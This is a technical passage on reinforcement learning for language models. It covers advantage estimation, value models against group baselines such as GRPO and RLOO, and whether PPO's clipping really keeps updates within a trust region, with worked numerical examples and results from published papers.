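PPO's loss needs an advantage for every token, but a reward model gives only one score for a whole response. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give the example of a proof that is correct until a small calculation error near the end. The proof gets a low score, so a method that gives every token the same advantage also lowers the probability of all the correct steps.

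PPO usually scores each token using a value model, a second large network that predicts the final score from a partial response. Several newer methods drop this network and assign the same advantage to every token in a response. The better choice depends mostly on the length of the responses and the accuracy of the value model.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Let $V(s_t)$ be the predicted value just before token $t$. With $\gamma = 1$, the temporal-difference residual of that token is

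$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The temporal-difference error for a token is the change in the value model's prediction after the token is added, plus any reward received at that token. After the last token there is no future reward to predict, so the next value is zero.

There are two simple ways to turn predictions into advantages. One is to use the residual alone. The other is to wait for the actual return and subtract $V(s_t)$, which equals the sum of all the residuals from token $t$ to the end, because the values in between cancel. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, joined the two with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

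$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the single residual, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the return minus the value. For values in between, each later residual gets less weight.

If a three-token response has predicted values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and a final reward of 1, the residuals are $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ and $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token's advantage is $0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.95^2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.76$.

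| Token | Value before it | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The choice of $\lambda$ trades bias against variance. In the "Buenos Aires" example, the policy picks each of the two tokens with probability 0.5, so the value is 0.25 at the start and 0.5 after "Buenos". The true advantage of "Buenos" is 0.25. At $\lambda = 1$, its estimated advantage is 0.75 when "Aires" follows and −0.25 when it doesn't, which is right on average but noisy. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is always 0.25.

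That holds only if the value model's predictions are right. Suppose it wrongly predicts 0.2 after "Buenos". At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage of "Buenos" becomes −0.05, so training pushes the policy away from the correct token, and more data doesn't fix this. At $\lambda = 1$ the average advantage is still 0.25, because the wrong prediction cancels out. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it is 0.235.

Schulman and colleagues tested the method with TRPO on simulated robots. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and $\lambda = 0$ did badly because of its bias. The value 0.95 carried over to language-model training as a common default.

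The parameter $\lambda$ also determines how much later steps affect a token's advantage. Suppose a good step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, and a mistake $k$ tokens later reduces it to zero. At $\lambda = 1$, the good step's advantage is −0.5 because the response failed. At $\lambda = 0.95$, its advantage is $0.3 - 0.8 \times 0.95^k$, which is positive if the mistake comes at least 20 tokens later. At $\lambda = 1$, the value model supplies a baseline for each token, but the advantage still compares that baseline with the final outcome.

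### A fourth large model

The value model for text is usually a language model with an output layer that produces one number per token. Training fits these numbers to the returns the policy obtained (the score minus the remaining reference penalties), typically by minimising the squared error.

The value model looks much like the reward model but serves a different purpose. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model stays frozen so that the training target doesn't change, whereas the value model has to keep learning because it predicts how well the current policy will do. The value model produces predictions for all positions in one forward pass, then needs a backward pass to update its weights.

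Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set the pattern that many later projects followed. They trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Unlike Ziegler and colleagues in earlier work, they gave the value model its own weights, because they found that if it shared weights with the policy, updates to the value estimate could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. They started the value model from the reward model's weights and made the policy, reward model and value model the same size.

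Training a value model takes a lot of memory. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. If each has 6.7 billion parameters, the total is nearly 27 billion. The value model takes more memory than the frozen reference and reward models because training also has to store its gradients and the optimiser's running averages.

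### Other samples as the baseline

If the program samples several responses to the same prompt, it can compute each response's baseline from the scores of the others, without an extra network.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses exactly this. For $K$ responses with scores $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

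$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}.$$

It then puts these advantages into PPO's clipped loss. A later variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), leaves out the division. For four responses that score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the three methods give these advantages.

| Method | Calculation for a score of 1 | Score of 1 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | $1 - 1/3$ | 0.67 | −0.67 |
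| GRPO | $(1 - 0.5)/0.5$ | 1 | −1 |
| Dr. GRPO | $1 - 0.5$ | 0.5 | −0.5 |

RLOO leaves a response's own score out of the baseline because including it would make the baseline depend on the action. Including it makes little difference in practice. Lambert shows that RLOO's advantage is always $K/(K-1)$ times Dr. GRPO's, here 4/3, so including the response's own score has the same effect as slightly lowering the learning rate.

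Other methods compute the baseline differently. According to the overview in *ARCA* (2026), ReMax uses the score of the response the policy produces when it always picks the most likely token, and REINFORCE++ normalises over the whole batch instead of over each prompt's group.

All of these methods give every token in a response the same advantage. Group methods also get no training signal from a prompt when all its responses score the same, since every advantage is then zero. A value model can still provide a signal in that case. For example, if it predicted 0.3 and all the responses scored 1, their tokens would get positive advantages.

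In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The two scores are from before and after reinforcement learning, so they give little evidence about whether PPO with a value model would have done better.

### Two biases in GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that two divisions in GRPO's loss distort what the policy learns.

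The first is by the length of the response. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much per token as one of 100 tokens, which favors long wrong answers over short ones. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

The second division is by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions because the standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Dividing by it triples the advantages when one answer out of eight is correct (a standard deviation of 0.33), but only doubles them when four are correct (0.5).

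Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had mostly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, without losing accuracy. The comparison suggests that the loss function caused part of the growth, which many researchers had read as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

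The length bias also occurs in implementations of PPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in all five open-source implementations they checked, although it does not appear in PPO's objective. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

The case against dividing by the standard deviation is less clear. Lambert points out that a question the policy answers correctly only once in many attempts may be the most useful in the batch, and removing the division gives it less weight.

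### A challenge to PPO on short responses

Ahmadian and colleagues went further and argued that RLHF needs neither the value model nor most of PPO's other components. They trained Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and Llama (7 billion) on two datasets: TL;DR, for summarising Reddit posts, and Anthropic's HH, for helpful and harmless dialogue. For a given dataset and base model, all the reinforcement learning methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with reference responses from the datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it preferred the trained model's response.

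| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a value model, $\lambda = 1$, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

(DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains on the human comparisons directly, without a reward model.)

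The two middle rows are the most useful for judging the value model, which did not improve results on these tasks. REINFORCE uses one crude baseline for all prompts, while the policy gradient method uses a learned baseline for every token, and REINFORCE did at least as well in all three columns.

With Llama on the dialogue data, the researchers also tried $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. Turning off PPO's clip made no meaningful difference, and if anything helped slightly. Clipping had been active less than 5% of the time on average, partly because they took only two gradient steps per batch and the first can't trigger the clip.

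Their explanation is that fine-tuning starts from a policy that is already good. A robot policy with random weights tries many different actions, so its gradient estimates are noisy and a bad update can be disastrous. A fine-tuned language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but gives substantial probability to only a few. After the first token of a response, the Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the single most likely token and over 90% on the top 16. Because the policy's choices are less random, a value model has less noise to remove, and the bias it adds isn't worth accepting.

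This argument is plausible, and the results across $\lambda$ support it, but how far PPO fell behind is harder to trust. On the dialogue task, the PPO-trained Llama model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 61 for RLOO with four samples and 47 for REINFORCE. A 20-point gap between PPO and a policy gradient method with its own value model suggests that something went wrong in the PPO runs, and a better-tuned PPO might have come much closer. A language model judged the responses, with no check against human preferences, and the researchers did not study over-optimisation.

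### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

A year later, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance saw a similar shortening of responses and traced it to the value model. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve competition mathematics with long chains of reasoning. A program checked the final answers and gave 1 for a correct one and −1 for a wrong one. With the usual settings, the responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, was only 5.6%.

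The checker did not score short answers higher, so the cause had to be in the advantages. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by token position and found that they were systematically higher for early tokens. They attribute this to two common practices.

Starting the value model from the reward model biases its predictions. A reward model learns to score finished responses and gives low scores to unfinished ones. A value model that starts from it therefore predicts higher values as the text gets longer, regardless of its content, so each new token looks like an improvement. Early tokens get the most false credit, which favours short responses.

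The other is training the value model with $\lambda = 0.95$. The final reward then has a weight of $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ for a token 100 positions earlier and practically zero for one 1,000 positions earlier, so for most of a long response the value model learns from its own predictions rather than from the outcome.

Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has a remedy for each. The value model first trains for about 100 steps on responses from the unchanged policy, with the actual final rewards as targets. During the main training, the value model continues with $\lambda = 1$, while the policy's advantages use a lower $\lambda$. The AIME results below are for responses limited to about 8,000 tokens.

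| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with value pretraining only | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on mathematics problems and GRPO scored 38.9%. GRPO was slightly ahead on science questions, 49.4% to 48.8%, and the two were almost level on programming problems.

The best $\lambda$ for the policy also differed from the one in *Back to Basics*. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99, but only 29.4% at 1. The two findings are compatible because the dialogue responses were a few dozen tokens long, so the tokens after any given one could add little noise to its advantage. In a solution thousands of tokens long, later tokens can add much more noise. The value model had also been repaired, so relying on its predictions did less harm.

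### VAPO and its ablations

The ByteDance team then built a fuller system on the same repairs. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, let $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\, l}.$$

This gives a $\lambda$ of 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000, so the weights always extend over roughly 5% of the response. Raising $\lambda$ with length limits the bias from an inaccurate value model on long responses. If the values were exact, no choice of $\lambda$ would introduce bias.

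VAPO scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, against 5% for plain PPO, 47% for a GRPO-trained model from DeepSeek and 50% for DAPO, a strong successor to GRPO. All four models started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team also removed each of VAPO's seven changes in turn.

| Change removed | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Pretraining the value model | 11 |
| Separate $\lambda$ for value model and policy | 33 |
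| $\lambda$ that depends on length | 45 |
| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 |

The three changes to the value estimates matter most, which supports the diagnosis in VC-PPO. The table is weaker evidence that a value model beats a group average, because VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers. DAPO lacks this step, which is unrelated to the value model. Without it, VAPO's lead over DAPO shrinks from 10 points to 4, or about one problem on a 30-problem exam. VAPO's own score looks reliable, since three repeated runs of the full system all peaked at 60 or 61.

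The last row of the table shows that, with the number of responses per batch fixed at 8,192, sampling 16 responses for each of 512 prompts worked better than sampling one for each of 8,192 prompts, even with a value model. The repeated sampling that group methods require is therefore not purely a drawback.

### When per-token credit is worth its cost

For summaries and chat replies of a few dozen tokens, the evidence favours a baseline from other samples. A value model makes most sense for long responses, where a single mistake can spoil thousands of good tokens. Even then, it must be accurate enough to justify a $\lambda$ below 1, because at $\lambda = 1$ it supplies only a baseline, which a group average provides with fewer resources. If only one response can be sampled per prompt, a group average isn't available and a learned baseline is more useful. Wen and colleagues report that current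 methods for problems with checkable answers almost all keep $\lambda$ very close to 1.

Group methods may also assign more precise credit than their formula suggests. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes that when a token appears in both right and wrong responses, the opposing updates to its probability cancel out. In the group with scores 1, 0, 0 and 1, an opening sentence shared by all four responses gets RLOO advantages of 0.67 twice and −0.67 twice, so its probability hardly changes. A wrong step that appears only in the two failures gets −0.67 twice, with nothing to offset it. In the experiments, tokens whose probability rose had higher value than those whose probability fell, in both right and wrong responses. Cancellation works best when responses overlap a lot, but long solutions to a hard problem soon diverge.

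Some recent work tries to make value models more accurate. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the value model reason in text before it estimates the value, instead of outputting a number directly. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) shows the value model several other attempts at the same problem, with their scores. In one of its examples, the policy makes a mistake and later corrects it, and the value model penalises only the mistake.

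Wen and colleagues tested how far such estimates can replace real outcomes. Their method, Actor-Critic with Action Chunking (AC2), cuts an earlier solution at a random point and samples several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each, while a whole solution can have up to 50,000. The model then rates how promising each continuation is on a scale from 0 to 1, comparing it with a correct solution if it has found one before. The advantage of a continuation is its rating minus the group's average. This amounts to $\lambda = 0$ with a chunk of text as the action, so most solutions don't have to be completed. Because the ratings come from the same weights as the policy, AC2 also needs no memory for a separate value model.

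AC2 uses the ratings only for problems where they have recently been close to the true results. For all other problems, it finishes the solutions and uses their real scores. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad-level proofs and tested it on 60 problems. GRPO reached its best score, 18.5%, after 120 training steps. AC2 passed that score after 90 steps and used 2.5 times less computation to generate text. AC2's best score was 20.6%, but this is a small lead on only 60 problems, so the saving in computation is more convincing.

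Progress stalled earlier when the researchers used the ratings, whether or not they were accurate, on every problem, and also when they used chunks of 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000. The better unit of credit in this experiment was therefore many pages of reasoning, whereas PPO's value model tries to score each token.

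## Does clipping keep the policy inside a trust region?

PPO's clipping restrains the policy but does not limit how far it can move, although papers often present clipping as a substitute for TRPO's limit on KL divergence that takes less computation. On control tasks, PPO has usually kept the policy close to the sampling policy on average, probably in large part because the learning rate was well chosen. Researchers working on language models have also objected that, with a large vocabulary, the probability ratio of one sampled token is a poor measure of how much the whole distribution has changed.

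### How a ratio escapes the band

Clipping stops a sample from pushing its own probability ratio further outside the clipping range. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that clipping does not pull the ratio back into the range. Updates from other samples can also still move the ratio.

Suppose one parameter raises the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, of the right answers to two prompts by equal amounts. The sampling policy answers the first prompt correctly with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9. If we consider only samples of right answers, the first prompt stops contributing to the gradient when its probability reaches 0.12, a ratio of 1.2, but the second keeps contributing because a ratio of 1.2 would need a probability above 1. Its gradient keeps raising the shared parameter, which also raises the first probability. When the second probability reaches 0.95, the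 first is 0.19, a ratio of 1.9. When the second reaches 0.99, the first is 0.55, a ratio of 5.5.

Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this. A sample outside the band moves further out, given a small enough step, whenever

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta L^{\text{CLIP}},\, \nabla_\theta w_t \big\rangle\, \hat{A}_t > 0,$$

which means that the gradient of the whole batch also pushes this sample's ratio outwards. On their simulated robotics tasks the condition held in 25% to 45% of cases. Momentum can have the same effect, because optimisers such as Adam carry part of the earlier gradients into later steps.

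Clipping cannot affect the first step on a batch. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) therefore conclude, in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, that the trust region depends heavily on how the program optimises the clipped objective, and much less on the objective itself. They suspect that this is why PPO is so sensitive to the learning rate and momentum.

A ratio inside the band does not guarantee a small change in the policy either. Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and samples the first. An update could leave the first at 0.5, cut the second to 0.0001 and raise the third to 0.4999. The sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the sampling policy is about 3.2 nats. Wang and colleagues proved that with three or more actions the divergence can be infinite while the sampled ratio stays in the band. Other samples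 from the same state might reveal the change, but a language model seldom generates the same long partial response twice.

*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) discusses both the studies that found unbounded ratios and an earlier argument that clipping does enforce a trust region if the step size is right. The two positions are compatible, but the step-size condition weakens the second considerably, because small enough steps keep a policy close to its starting point with or without clipping.

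### What PPO does on control tasks

Engstrom and colleagues measured how far the policy moved per update while training agents to control a simulated humanoid. They compared TRPO, the standard PPO code and a stripped-down PPO with only the core algorithm. In both versions of PPO, the largest ratios were regularly above the clipping limit, but the average KL divergence stayed low compared with a TRPO limit of 0.07 nats. The average KL divergence rose throughout training in the stripped-down version, but in the standard version it peaked about halfway and then fell. Both versions clip the same way, so the difference must come from the rest of the code.

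Wang and colleagues found larger violations on six tasks with $\epsilon = 0.2$. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task, and on three tasks more than 30% of all ratios ended outside the band. The largest KL divergence across sampled states also grew during training.

These results are compatible because a policy can change a lot in a few states but little on average. In practice, even TRPO limits only the average change, and well-tuned PPO limits it about as well.

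### How much of PPO's success comes from clipping

The standard PPO code contains nine details that the 2017 paper barely mentions or leaves out. Engstrom and colleagues list them:

- clipping of the value estimates
- scaling of the rewards
- clipping of the rewards
- normalisation of the observations
- clipping of the observations
- a special choice of initial weights
- a falling learning rate
- hyperbolic tangent activations
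- a cap on the size of the gradient

They tested every combination of four of these (value clipping, reward scaling, initial weights and the falling learning rate) on a walker and a humanoid. They ran each of the 16 combinations with five random seeds, using the learning rate that worked best for that combination. The highest rewards required all of them except value clipping.

To separate the effect of these details from that of the algorithm, they then removed the details from PPO and added similar ones to TRPO, basing each estimate on at least 80 trained agents. The details affected performance more than the choice between PPO's step and TRPO's did, and the researchers attribute most of PPO's lead over TRPO to the details. This seriously weakens the 2017 comparison with TRPO as evidence for clipping. It weakens the 2017 test of clipping against no restraint much less, because that test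 varied the objective.

Wang and colleagues instead kept the standard code and either widened the band to $\epsilon = 0.6$ or removed clipping. With either change, PPO failed on every task, and the ratios and KL divergences were much larger. PPO therefore seems to need the clip as well as the other details of the standard code on these tasks.

They also tested whether stricter control would help. Their method, Truly PPO, makes two changes. It looks at the KL divergence in a state instead of the ratio, and it replaces the flat part of the objective with a penalty that pulls the policy back:

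$$w_t \hat{A}_t - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

The penalty applies only when the divergence exceeds a limit and the ratio has moved in the direction that increases the surrogate objective. The table shows average rewards over the last 40% of training, with ten seeds per task.

| Task | PPO | Truly PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
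| Humanoid | 6,621 | 6,857 | 4,254 |
| Half cheetah | 4,600 | 5,159 | 1,840 |
| Walker | 3,276 | 4,085 | 3,432 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,264 | 2,757 |
| Swimmer | 100 | 94 | 107 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −6.4 | −6.0 |

Truly PPO beat PPO on five of the six tasks, by as much as 25% on the walker. TRPO, which explicitly limits the distance between the old and new policies, beat PPO on only three and did far worse on the half cheetah and the humanoid. Only PPO and its variants shared the same code, so TRPO may have done worse because it lacked some of their implementation details. Better control of the distance helped, but other differences between the methods also affected the results.

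### When the surrogate misleads

A trust region is meant to keep the policy where the surrogate objective is reliable. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested that reliability in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. They took policies at several stages of training, moved the weights along the direction of the next update, and compared the surrogate with the true reward, estimated from about a million state-action pairs per point.

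Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward agreed fairly well. Later, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. Using much more data for each update largely solved this problem for TRPO, but moving in PPO's update direction still consistently lowered the true reward.

The gradient estimates were also poor. With the usual 2,000 or so samples per update, they correlated only weakly with a gradient computed from ten million samples, and sometimes not at all or negatively. Yet the agents kept improving. PPO therefore works on these tasks without meeting the conditions that are supposed to explain its success, and Ilyas and colleagues do not offer another explanation.

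*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* uses a simple constructed problem to show how clipping can fail. Each action is a single number, and only actions between −1.0 and −0.8 earn a reliable reward. The policy, a normal distribution, quickly found this interval and narrowed, but after about ten updates it drifted away. When a normal distribution is narrow, a sample in its tail can cause a very large update, so one noisy reward could move the policy out of the interval in a single step. Clipping then provides no gradient to bring it back. Adding a KL penalty supplies that gradient, and it made training more robust.

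The second problem has 100 actions. One gives a reward of 1, roughly half of the others give nothing, and the rest give about 0.5. If the best action is missing from a batch, clipped PPO raises the probability of the mediocre ones by the full 20% that clipping allows, which makes the best action even less likely to be sampled. About half of the runs got stuck on a mediocre action. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 still left 15% of them stuck, while PPO with a KL penalty succeeded in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, PPO reached the best action only about 30% of the time with the penalty and less than 10% with clipping. The same paper found that the two methods performed about equally well on standard robotics tasks when the policy used a bounded distribution, so these failures matter mainly where good actions are rare among many alternatives.

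### One token as a measure of distance

A language model has far more than 100 actions. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues that a ratio is the wrong quantity to limit when the vocabulary is large. The total variation distance between the two policies is an average over tokens from the sampling policy:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\left|\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - 1\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[|w - 1|\big].$$

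PPO checks whether $|w_t - 1|$ exceeds $\epsilon$ for the one token it sampled, so it relies on a single-sample estimate of this average.

Such an estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an update lowers one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 and raises the only alternative's from 0.01 to 0.20. The distance is 0.19. Sampling the common token gives a ratio of 0.81 and an estimate of 0.096, while sampling the rare token gives a ratio of 20 and an estimate of 9.5, although the distance can never exceed 1. The estimates average to the correct distance, $0.99 \times 0.096 + 0.01 \times 9.5 \approx 0.19$, but PPO acts on each one separately.

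The errors also depend on how likely the token was to begin with.

| Change | Ratio | Probability moved | Does PPO clip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Yes |
| Bad token falls from 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No |

PPO blocks the first change and allows the second, which moves about 19 times as much probability. The paper predicts that rare tokens will be learned slowly and that common ones will make training unstable, and it tests both predictions.

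Researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and removed the clip for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best and made training much faster. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy's entropy high but sped up training only slightly. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but the policy then lost its variety and the reward fell.

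For the second, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Training collapsed with no restraint. It became stable when they blocked only the updates to bad tokens whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more, which were at most 0.5% of all updates. A looser threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. This is good evidence that a few large probability shifts cause most of the instability, though small differences between the generation and training software also contributed to the drift in these runs.

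### Limiting the divergence instead

The same paper proposes Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). It keeps PPO's one-sided rule, which never blocks a ratio from moving back towards 1, but applies it when an estimate of the divergence, $D_t$, exceeds a limit $\delta$:

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_t > \delta \text{ and } (w_t - 1)\,\hat{A}_t > 0,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

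The objective is the average of $M_t\, w_t\, \hat{A}_t$. Storing the full distribution for every token would take too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO treats the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation distance is then $|\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)|$. Another version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens.

The next table shows the probability at which each rule stops pushing a token further, using the limits from most of the large DPPO experiments.

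| Sampled token | PPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | DPPO, total variation limit 0.2 | DPPO, KL limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good token at 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Bad token at 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Bad token at 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

With a limit of 0.2, the total variation version is never stricter than the standard clip, because the clip's threshold is a fifth of the token's old probability, which is never more than 0.2. It even allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that motivated the method. Its gains over clipping must therefore come almost entirely from letting token probabilities change more. Only the KL version also limits common tokens more tightly than the clip does.

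Like clipping, the two-option estimate misses changes in probability among the tokens that were not sampled. In the earlier example with three tokens, the sampled token's probability did not change, so the estimated distance is 0 although the true distance is 0.4. This may rarely matter in practice, since the version that tracks 20 tokens performed about the same.

The researchers compared both simple versions of DPPO with GRPO and CISPO, a method without a trust region, in five set-ups using Qwen models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster and reached higher AIME scores than GRPO in all five. Training collapsed with GRPO in one set-up and with CISPO in another.

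They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses. The win rate, corrected for response length, rose from 59.4% to 77.1% with GRPO and to 80.9% with DPPO after 150 steps. By step 450, the DPPO policy's score from the reward model had risen from 51 to 70, but checkpoints after step 150 did worse on AlpacaEval, so a better measure of each update's size did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

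### A bound for finite responses

DPPO's developers also wanted a guarantee for text, because the constant in TRPO's bound is infinite without discounting. For responses of at most $T$ tokens and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L' - 2 R_{\max}\, T(T-1)\,\big(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2,$$

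where $L'$ is the gain that the surrogate predicts and $D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance at any token. As in TRPO's bound, the error comes from pairs of tokens where the policies differ, and the number of pairs grows with $T^2$. In the "Buenos Aires" example, two probabilities each changed by 0.1. The bound allows an error of 0.04, and the actual error was 0.01.

At ordinary lengths the bound is useless. With 1,000 tokens, a maximum distance of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error term is

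$$2 \times 1 \times 1{,}000 \times 999 \times 0.01^2 \approx 200,$$

although the expected reward cannot change by more than 1. The error term falls below 1 only if no token's distribution moves by more than about 0.0007. At DPPO's own limit of 0.2, it is about 80,000.

A second bound in the paper has an error term of $4R_{\max}$ times the sum of the average distances at each token. This term grows more slowly with length, but the bound can only limit how much worse the policy gets. It can never guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate gain is at most $2R_{\max}$ times the same sum.

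Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived tighter bounds in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They mainly used the fact that KL divergences add up along a response. Pinsker's inequality turns the sum into a distance that grows only with the square root of the number of tokens, $T$. If the divergence of the whole response is also small, the error grows only in proportion to $T$. The table gives the bounds for a response of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token and 0.01 nats over the whole response.

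| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| From the KL divergence at each token | $T^{3/2}$ | 35 |
| Also using the KL divergence of the response | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Also using total variation distances | $T$ | 4.1 |

The last row assumes total variation distances somewhat smaller than Pinsker's inequality ensures. The rewards in the example run from 0 to 1, so an error of 4.1 rules nothing out, even though it is about 400 times smaller than 1,677. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe their guarantee as non-vacuous.

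### Dropping whole responses

All these bounds depend on the token where the two policies differ most. Li and colleagues argue that ignoring that token's gradient is not enough, because the policies still differ there and every later token in the response depends on it. Their method, Trust Region Masking, computes the exact KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current policy at every token. If the largest value in a response exceeds a limit, the whole response contributes no gradient.

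The guarantee applies only if the limit holds for every partial response the policy could produce, including those absent from the batch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the mask removes anything, this condition has failed and the guarantee no longer applies. They consider the mask useful for discarding unreliable gradients and as a warning sign, and they recommend checking that training accepts at least 70% of responses.

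The program also drops long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the program drops about 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. Li and colleagues suggest variants that correct for length.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned mathematics with GRPO. Clipping made training less stable than importance weighting alone. With masking, training stayed stable and AIME scores improved. A limit of 0.05 nats on the largest divergence worked, and so did a limit of 0.001 on the average. Training failed when either limit was doubled and used alone, but it worked when both doubled limits were applied together. The stability is useful, but the theory does not explain it, because the limit of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the theoretical example and would raise the bound from 8.2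 to about 183.

### Four other changes to the clip

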